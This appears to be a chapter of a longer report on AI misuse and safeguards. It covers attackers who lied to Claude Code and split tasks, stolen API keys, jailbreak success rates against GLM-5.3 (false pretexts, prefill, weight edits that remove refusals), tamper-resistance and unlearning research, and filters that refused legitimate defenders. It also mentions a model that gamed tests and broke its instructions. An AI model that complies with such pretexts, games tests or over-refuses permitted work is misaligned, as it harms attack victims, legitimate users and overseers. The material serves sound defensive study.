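Developers have published cases in which attackers lied about their purpose or didn't state it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work.

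The attackers told the model that it worked for a legitimate security company and was carrying out defensive tests. They also divided the operation into small tasks that seemed innocent. Real security companies routinely attack their clients' networks with permission. A model has no way to check from the conversation whether a particular client has agreed, because clients give permission through contracts and phone calls.

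Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the service. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. A stolen key gives the attacker free computing power and the owner's good reputation, which undermines any safeguard that relies on the customer's identity.

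In another case, the purpose was not visible in any single conversation. A company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companionship service, which would be legitimate if its users knew they were talking to a machine.

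The biology cases are the hardest to judge. Anthropic describes five groups of users whose work had a plausible scientific purpose, such as a grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system or a search for painkillers in animal venoms. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous. Anthropic's filters blocked some of this work but let most of it through in the two toxin cases. This was by design, because the filters targeted known biological weapons and these users were studying new compounds.

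Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It compares their situation with the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, in which most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If those researchers had honestly told a model what their work was for, they would still have been wrong.

Anthropic often became suspicious for reasons outside the science. The users were in countries it does not serve, hid their location, and in some cases had links to military or state institutions. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its rules on supported regions. It concluded that in highly technical dual-use subjects "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

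These reports describe only misuse that Anthropic detected, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. They show that attackers use such pretexts, but not how often, or how many attackers succeed undetected. Anthropic also has an interest in how readers interpret the reports, since it sells the restricted access it recommends as the solution.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

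If a service cannot determine why a user wants an answer, it can still control how much help the answer gives. OpenAI trains its models to do this with a method called *safe completion*. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to correct a weakness of refusal training. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about fireworks when the wording was neutral but refused outright when it was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

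The method builds on deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining with an explanation and some safer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by

r = h · s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn credit for helpfulness by suggesting a good alternative, even if it does not do what the user asked. With some invented scores for a dual-use question, the rewards might be:

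| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The overview earns the most reward, and the model can learn to give it without deciding whether the user is honest. OpenAI changed its policy to match, and now judges requests about wrongdoing by whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than by whether the user seems to be seeking advice on it.

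Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe completion. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and did about as well on the rest, apart from a small decline on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They judged its answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful 30% of the time.

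The new models' unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, OpenAI's grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safe completion may not explain all of the improvement.

The wording of a request still matters more than it should. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models adjust their help to the apparent intent of a request, found that some models changed their behaviour when the wording changed slightly, and that some answers were unsafe even though they were general. OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, but an attacker can avoid this refusal by not disclosing their intention.

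Safe completion disadvantages experts with a legitimate need for detail. A virologist who asks about a laboratory method already knows the general overview and may find it no more useful than a refusal. Safe completion also does not prevent users from splitting a forbidden request into harmless parts. Each of the two digits in the forbidden sum is a safe answer, with s equal to 1, so the reward gives the model no reason to withhold either.

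### Following an account over time

A service that reviews each account's history can refuse a request that seems harmless alone but would be harmful combined with earlier answers. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this kind of review to be far easier than building safety into a model. An account may have made hundreds of requests, and analysts have time to consider them together. They can also use evidence from outside the service, such as a disinformation campaign that has already appeared on social media.

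In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic analysts Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 banned accounts on a scale from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Neither technical skill nor the number of attack techniques predicted the rest of the score well. A better sign was use of the model inside a network the person had already broken into. The 54 accounts that used it to move between machines on a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

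An analyst can recognise a stage of an attack much more easily from a long history than from one command, which might be an administrator's routine work. However, Guru and colleagues chose the accounts they studied partly because those accounts had enough detail to classify, so their results provide little evidence about attackers whose histories look ordinary.

An attacker can evade checks on an account's record by using several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares requests from different users. It groups similar requests as they arrive and, when enough mildly suspicious ones collect in a group, has a language model read them together. In simulated traffic, it caught attacks spread over many accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, with almost no delay for roughly 99% of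 requests. Its advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew, and a real service may have far more traffic than the simulation.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no analysis of the request record alone can reveal whether the people behind unconnected accounts are combining their answers. If one user asks for the first digit and another asks for the second, the record looks the same whether they are partners or have never met. A service therefore needs other evidence, such as reliable proof of identity.

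The digits also make the task look easier than it is, because the operator knows which sum to protect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody can list all harmful purposes in advance, so a real monitor must recognise plans that its designers never thought of. Each company also has only its own records. The dating-app company used models from several providers for different jobs, and Anthropic could see only the activity that went through Claude.

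Monitoring reduces users' privacy somewhat, because the company has to keep their conversations. Some business customers pay for services that keep no records. In one of the biology cases, a platform used such a service to hide the work of dozens of researchers, and sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

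### Checking who is asking

Trusted access gives a sensitive capability only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. This lowers q, the share of senders who mean harm. Suppose H, the harm from answering a malicious user, is 1,000 times B, the benefit of answering a legitimate one. If one in 500 members of the public who send a certain request means harm, but only one in 10,000 vetted users does, the company should refuse the public and answer the vetted users, even though both groups send the same text.

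OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, with a model that refuses legitimate security work less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that verified users still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation.

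In April 2026, Anthropic gave its most capable model first to organisations that secure critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it always meant to widen this access, and that the public model, Fable 5, was the first step. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted organisations, though in *Claude Mythos 5.2* Anthropic invites security teams to apply for advanced cyber capabilities on this and several other models.

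Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the models were new and the Mythos models had few users. Vetting also makes approved users targets for attackers. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Checking someone's identity does not establish their purpose, because a verified employee can turn dishonest or lose control of a key.

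Defenders who do not get access have a reasonable complaint, because they may need to write a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous or a repair works, and a service that refuses attackers will also refuse them. OpenAI says its programme aims to "reduce friction for defenders", an admission that its ordinary safeguards get in their way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Volunteers who maintain free software and researchers without a well-known employer probably find it hardest to prove who they are, although much of the world's software depends on them.

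Vetted organisations depend on continued access. Cyber Security News reported that when a US government order led Anthropic to suspend its models in June 2026, the roughly 200 vetted organisations lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Four days later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and which refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks.

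## What control is lost when others run the weights

Anthropic was able to suspend Mythos 5 in June 2026 because its customers had access to the model but no copy of it. Z.ai could not have done the same with GLM-5.2, because anyone who had downloaded the weights had a working model that neither the company nor a government could switch off.

How much control a developer keeps depends mostly on whose machines hold the weights. The table compares four common arrangements. A *closed* model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's request.

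| | Developer's own service | Closed model sold through a cloud company | Open-weight model at a third-party host | Model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the system prompt? | Developer, or a business customer | Cloud company's customer | Host or its customer | User |
| Who sets the filters? | Developer | Cloud company and developer, depending on their contract | Host | User |
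| Who sees the logs? | Developer | Usually the cloud company | Host | User |
| Who can ban a user? | Developer | Cloud company | Host, from its own service only | Nobody |
| Who can repair a flaw? | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer, once the cloud company installs the new version | Anyone, but the host decides whether to install it | Anyone, but the user decides whether to install it |
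| Who can withdraw the model? | Developer | Developer or cloud company | Host, from its own service only | Nobody |

A developer that runs its own service also learns from the attacks on it. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic developed better classifiers for malicious activity and worked on detecting large, distributed attacks. It has since opened a programme for security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. When Anthropic fixes a flaw, the fix applies to every user's next request.

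Selling a closed model through a cloud company splits these controls between two businesses. Microsoft, for instance, itself screens the data that customers use to fine-tune models on its cloud. Together the two companies can still do everything a developer can do alone, but the company that knows the model best may not be the one reading the logs, and a person with an account at each looks like two unrelated customers.

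A third-party host of an open-weight model can also filter, log and ban users, but only on its own machines. A user it bans can get the same model from another host, instead of having to switch to a different model as they would after a ban from a closed one. Little data seems to exist on which filters these hosts apply, so it is unclear how much protection they add in practice. Hosts that sell the same model compete largely on price and convenience, which gives them a reason to leave filters out. Cost alone does little to justify this, since Anthropic's latest filters add less than 1% to the cost of running a model.

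Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out that users who run a model on their own machines have full control over it, and nobody can revoke their access. Attackers can also make a million jailbreak attempts there without anyone noticing, whereas on a hosted service they would leave a trail of flagged attempts.

### Why a release cannot be undone

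Weights are files, and a copy works as well as the original. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's download page for the successor to GLM-5.2, showed 410,074 downloads in one month, though many were probably repeat or automated downloads. Even if each download had produced a separate copy, and Z.ai then withdrew the model and persuaded 99.99% of the downloaders to delete it, about 41 copies would remain, and any one of them could supply everyone else.

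Platforms face the same problem when they take a model down. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found five that hid a malicious Windows program. Hugging Face disabled them after 2,428 downloads, but Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that one copy was still live on another platform.

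A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but the repair protects only those who adopt it. This works fairly well for ordinary software because people benefit from installing security updates. But an update that makes a model refuse more requests restricts its users, so anyone who wants to use the model for a crime has a strong reason to keep the old version.

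The repair is still worth publishing, because shops that run an open-weight model on their websites and careful hosts both want the model to resist abusive customers. But each has to hear about the new version, test it and install it. Some will put this off because the new version may answer differently from the one they built their software around, or refuse more requests from honest customers.

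### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training, which included practice at finding security flaws. It also got much better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome into working attacks, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The company wrote that this capability "developed faster than we expected".

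Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. American developers use much the same protections, but only the trained refusals would remain in a downloaded copy of the model.

Z.ai therefore held the weights back. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and planned to spend two weeks testing and strengthening its safeguards before release. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not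 control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It published them around the end of August.

The delay does not seem to have covered every model in the family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, while the full model's weights were still due. The article describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, in contrast to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

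Two weeks is enough time to find bad failures in a model's refusals, and perhaps to fix some, but it is short for repairing the software the model can attack. The vetted defenders who received Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and they had nearly five months before the weights of a comparable model became public. Z.ai made defenders a similar offer, to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

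### How capable the published model is

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They concluded that, like Mythos Preview, the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Vonk, a blogger who often argues for running models locally, put their figures in a table with those CAISI had published on 17 September and Z.ai's own result (*Open weights, no brakes*, 2026).

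| Tester | Test | What the score counts | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | Complete attacks in 410 attempts | 50 (12%) | 56 (14%), Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | 100 tasks using open-source software | Full control over what a program does next | 4% | 6%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100%, best US model |
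| Z.ai | ExploitBench | Average progress per task | 54.4% | 78.0%, Claude Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's and CAISI's findings agree quite well, although Anthropic's make GLM-5.3 look almost level with its rival and CAISI's make it look far behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of rival. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, while CAISI used the best American model it had tested and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on a combined measure. Mythos Preview was the leading model four months before Z.ai's announcement. The gap of six attempts between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is also small enough to be due to chance.

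In one of Anthropic's more realistic tests, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Both demonstrations were selected, and the professionals who ran them knew what to ask for and could recognise a useful result, so a novice would probably do worse.

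Later testing by the security company Irregular had more mixed results. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in other tests.

Open-weight models have been quickly closing the gap with closed ones. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, could not run code of its choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the alarm may exceed the threat, but Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 came only about two months later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from the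 six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Restricting a closed model therefore seems to give defenders a few months before anyone can download something similar.

### How well its refusals held

Before any tampering, GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways around its refusals in a simulated environment, with 50 attempts at each. The model complied 64% of the time when they falsely told it that it was taking part in an authorised exercise, 92% of the time when they used their control over the text it continues from, and every time after they altered its weights to remove its refusals.

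None of this worked on Claude, but its users can't try all of it. They can tell the model a false story, and Claude refused when Anthropic tried this. They can't access the weights, and Anthropic's API does not let them control the start of the model's reasoning. The 64% figure is therefore some evidence of how well Z.ai had trained and protected its model, while the other two figures mostly reflect the decision to publish the weights. Claude might be just as vulnerable if anyone outside Anthropic had its weights.

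In a separate test, the altered model still refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests. This is compatible with its perfect compliance in the simulation, because a model that refused 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of complying 50 times in a row. The altered model's score on science questions did not drop, which fits the earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal activity.

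Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Z.ai had spent two weeks on safety testing, which Vonk notes Anthropic's post does not mention. He suggests that both companies could be right, because whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks turned out to be removable. The safeguards stop someone who asks openly for help with a crime and gives up when refused, but they do very little against anyone prepared to lie and nothing against someone who has the altered weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to its own models.

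### One removal serves everyone

Altering the weights took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced with the method would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. The work also takes knowledge most criminals don't have.

The cost and skill needed to remove a model's safeguards matter less than they might seem to, because only one person has to do the work. If someone spends $4,400 and shares the result with 1,000 people, the cost is $4.40 each, and none of the others needs to know how it was done. If 1,000 people could remove a model's safeguards, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so and publishing the result, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. These numbers are invented, but people did post modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

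The model's size is a better barrier. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, while a good graphics card in a home computer has a few tens of gigabytes. The model uses only about 40 billion parameters for any one token, which makes it faster, but the selection changes from token to token, so it has to keep all 753 billion in memory. Running it at that precision takes at least ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

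People can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, and GLM-5.3's page listed 37 such versions. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 would still fill about 377 gigabytes, too much for nearly all home computers. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes, which a small business or a well-equipped hobbyist could run. It was also the version that turned the Chrome flaw into a working attack for about $20.

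Someone who does not own the hardware can rent it. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour, so ten chips would cost about $20 an hour. The renter also has to set up the model across several chips, connect it to the tools it needs and keep it running. That would put off many casual users, but probably not an organised criminal group. Renting restores some outside control, because the rental company can close the account and trace the payment, though it may not know what the machines are doing.

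The easiest way to use a large open-weight model is to pay a host that already runs it. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of comparable American models. A user who pays a host needs no hardware or technical skill, but the host can again log and filter their requests or ban them. A model's size therefore protects best against misuse where it pushes people towards hosts that use these controls, and it will protect less as smaller models become more capable.

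### Modified models on public platforms

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. That is about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public models counted in the November scan. The figure is a rough guide to the supply of such models and a poor guide to the danger, because it relies on labels that uploaders choose and counts a small model for writing adult fiction the same as a large one that can break into a network.

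Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do these things, but its maker may not have designed it to, and the ban seems to depend on the maker's intent. In early October, the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. Another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, which is in line with Anthropic's results for its own altered copy.

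Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left others that their makers also advertised for attacks. One of those makers claimed to have tested a model by having it write working ransomware. A rule based on what a model is designed for is easy to evade if the platform judges design by the advertising, since the uploader can change the description without changing the weights. A rule based on what the model will do would be harder to evade, but the platform would have to test thousands of models, and it would also remove some that people use for honest work.

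The people who make these models say that others want them mainly for honest work. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that removal simply turns a model into "an answering machine". He also said that most of the demand came from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same findings. He is not a neutral source, and nobody can check his claim, because a platform can count downloads but cannot track what people do with the files afterwards.

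Security professionals have a real need for unrestricted models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help them investigate vulnerabilities. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's models when American models declined to help because of their guardrails, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. This is good evidence that strict filters can fail defenders when they need help. It is weaker evidence for removing safeguards, since Hugging Face seems to have used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it.

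Woodward calls the platform "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He grants that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks that giving everyone a model without them is a different matter. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits because nobody can control a model after its release. Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He reportedly wants a middle way in which people could customise models without removing every safeguard.

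People who download modified models can also put themselves at risk. Faisal reports that two of the five models with hidden malicious software were advertised as "uncensored".

### Looking for attacks without logs

By 6 October, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb, credits this observation to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming forecasts, which implied that visible damage would come quickly.

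But a month is a short time, and attacks with a downloaded model are hard to attribute. Nearly everything known about the misuse of Claude comes from Anthropic's logs. No company has such logs for a model on an attacker's machine, so investigators have to work from what they find on the victim's side. They sometimes succeed. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. But it is usually much harder to identify which model wrote a piece of malicious code than to tell that the code is malicious.

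Since nobody can recall GLM-5.3, defenders can only repair the systems it is used to attack, though they can also use it to find the flaws. Repairs work best for browsers and other software that updates itself. A security vendor quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight attack tools to do the most damage to older networked cameras, door-entry panels and building controls. Owners of these devices often do not know exactly which ones they have, and seldom install updates.

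## Attempts to build lasting safeguards into the weights

Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to raise that price by building in safeguards that survive changes to the weights. *Tamper resistance* is the amount of effort it takes to undo such a safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make undoing them laborious.

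Developers can train a model against simulated tampering, try to erase dangerous knowledge from it, or keep it from learning that knowledge.

### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary safety training makes a model behave well as released but does not account for what happens when someone trains it further. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method that makes the model's behaviour after an attack part of the training goal.

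TAR starts from a model that already has some safeguard and runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful material for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how well this tampered copy does on harmful material, then adjusts the original weights so that the next tampered copy will do worse. The team ran the outer loop 750 times to protect dangerous knowledge, using several kinds of simulated attack. The training minimises

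λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked copy is bad at the harmful task, and E averages it over the attacks. L_retain rises if the original model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or if its internal activity on that text drifts. The two λs set the balance.

It is impractical to calculate exactly how a small change in θ would affect the result of a 64-step attack, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the change that would make the attacked copy worse and applies that change to the original.

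The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. When the team simply tried to make the attacker's error large, the error shot up for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. It worked better to reward high entropy, so that the attacked copy spread its probability widely over possible next tokens. (Token Buncher, the defence against reinforcement learning, does the opposite and makes the model almost certain of its next token.)

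Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons work but not itself hazardous. Random guessing would score 25% on average. The table shows average scores before and after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long. RMU is an older method meant to erase knowledge.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack | General knowledge, no safeguard → TAR |
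|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept the model close to guessing, while RMU lost most of its effect. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept in a model they want people to use. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against one with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

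Even in the original tests, TAR's resistance varied when the attacker trained only a small add-on to the weights or used settings unlike those in the simulated attacks. Results from outside testers have since been less favourable to the whole family of methods. Casper and colleagues write that defenders often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but that the best result to hold up under outside attack was several hundred steps. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that tests on one kind of modification overstate how durable a defence is.

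### Erasing what the model knows

A model that has lost its knowledge of pathogens would be of little use to an attacker even if its refusals were removed. *Unlearning* tries to remove such knowledge by training a finished model on two sets of text, a *forget set* about the dangerous subject and a *retain set* about everything else. The simplest version reverses normal training by increasing the model's prediction error on the forget set. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern for text in the forget set and keeps it as it was for text in the retain set.

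Unlearning does little damage to a model's ordinary abilities. In the biosecurity test, RMU lowered the Llama model's general-knowledge score by only 1.5 points. But fine-tuning restored nearly all of the unlearned knowledge, as the table shows.

That alone does not prove the knowledge was still there, because the attacker might have taught it again. Attacks with harmless data give better evidence. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach virology, so that knowledge must already have been in the weights. The survey reports the conclusion that unlearning, like safety fine-tuning, mostly obscures knowledge instead of removing it.

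One explanation for this fragility is that unlearning leaves the model's weights in a narrow dip in the loss landscape, where a small change in any of several directions can move them out. Methods that look for a wider, flatter dip resist relearning better. However, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings. Some had seemed to slow it, but only when the attacker trained in small steps.

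### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Because knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. *Pretraining data filtering* removes text about a dangerous subject before pretraining begins. The training objective stays the same, and the model learns to predict the remaining text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, gave this idea its best-known test. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered out material related to biological threats. The filter had two stages:

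1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed at once.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Much of that text was harmless, but the team found no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests. It warns that removing so much text could have effects those tests miss.

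The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, under more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful text.

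In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They put more hope in the right text being hard to get. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to build, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than this harmless substitute. But nobody has measured how good an attacker's data must be, so the size of this barrier is unknown.

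Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no particular facts and can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning how to culture a virus but cannot make it refuse to write a scam email.

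The team also tried teaching the model falsehoods. It had a language model rewrite the biothreat documents with incorrect content and mixed the rewritten versions into the last stage of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

### Finer filters and active suppression

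Dangerous facts can sit in a few sentences of an otherwise useful document. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the useful text or let the dangerous sentences through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on two medical exams and no worse than normal on other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

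A model trained on filtered text may still learn some medicine from what remains. To counter this, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, followed every 50 steps of normal pretraining on filtered text with one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. This is the simplest form of unlearning. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one.

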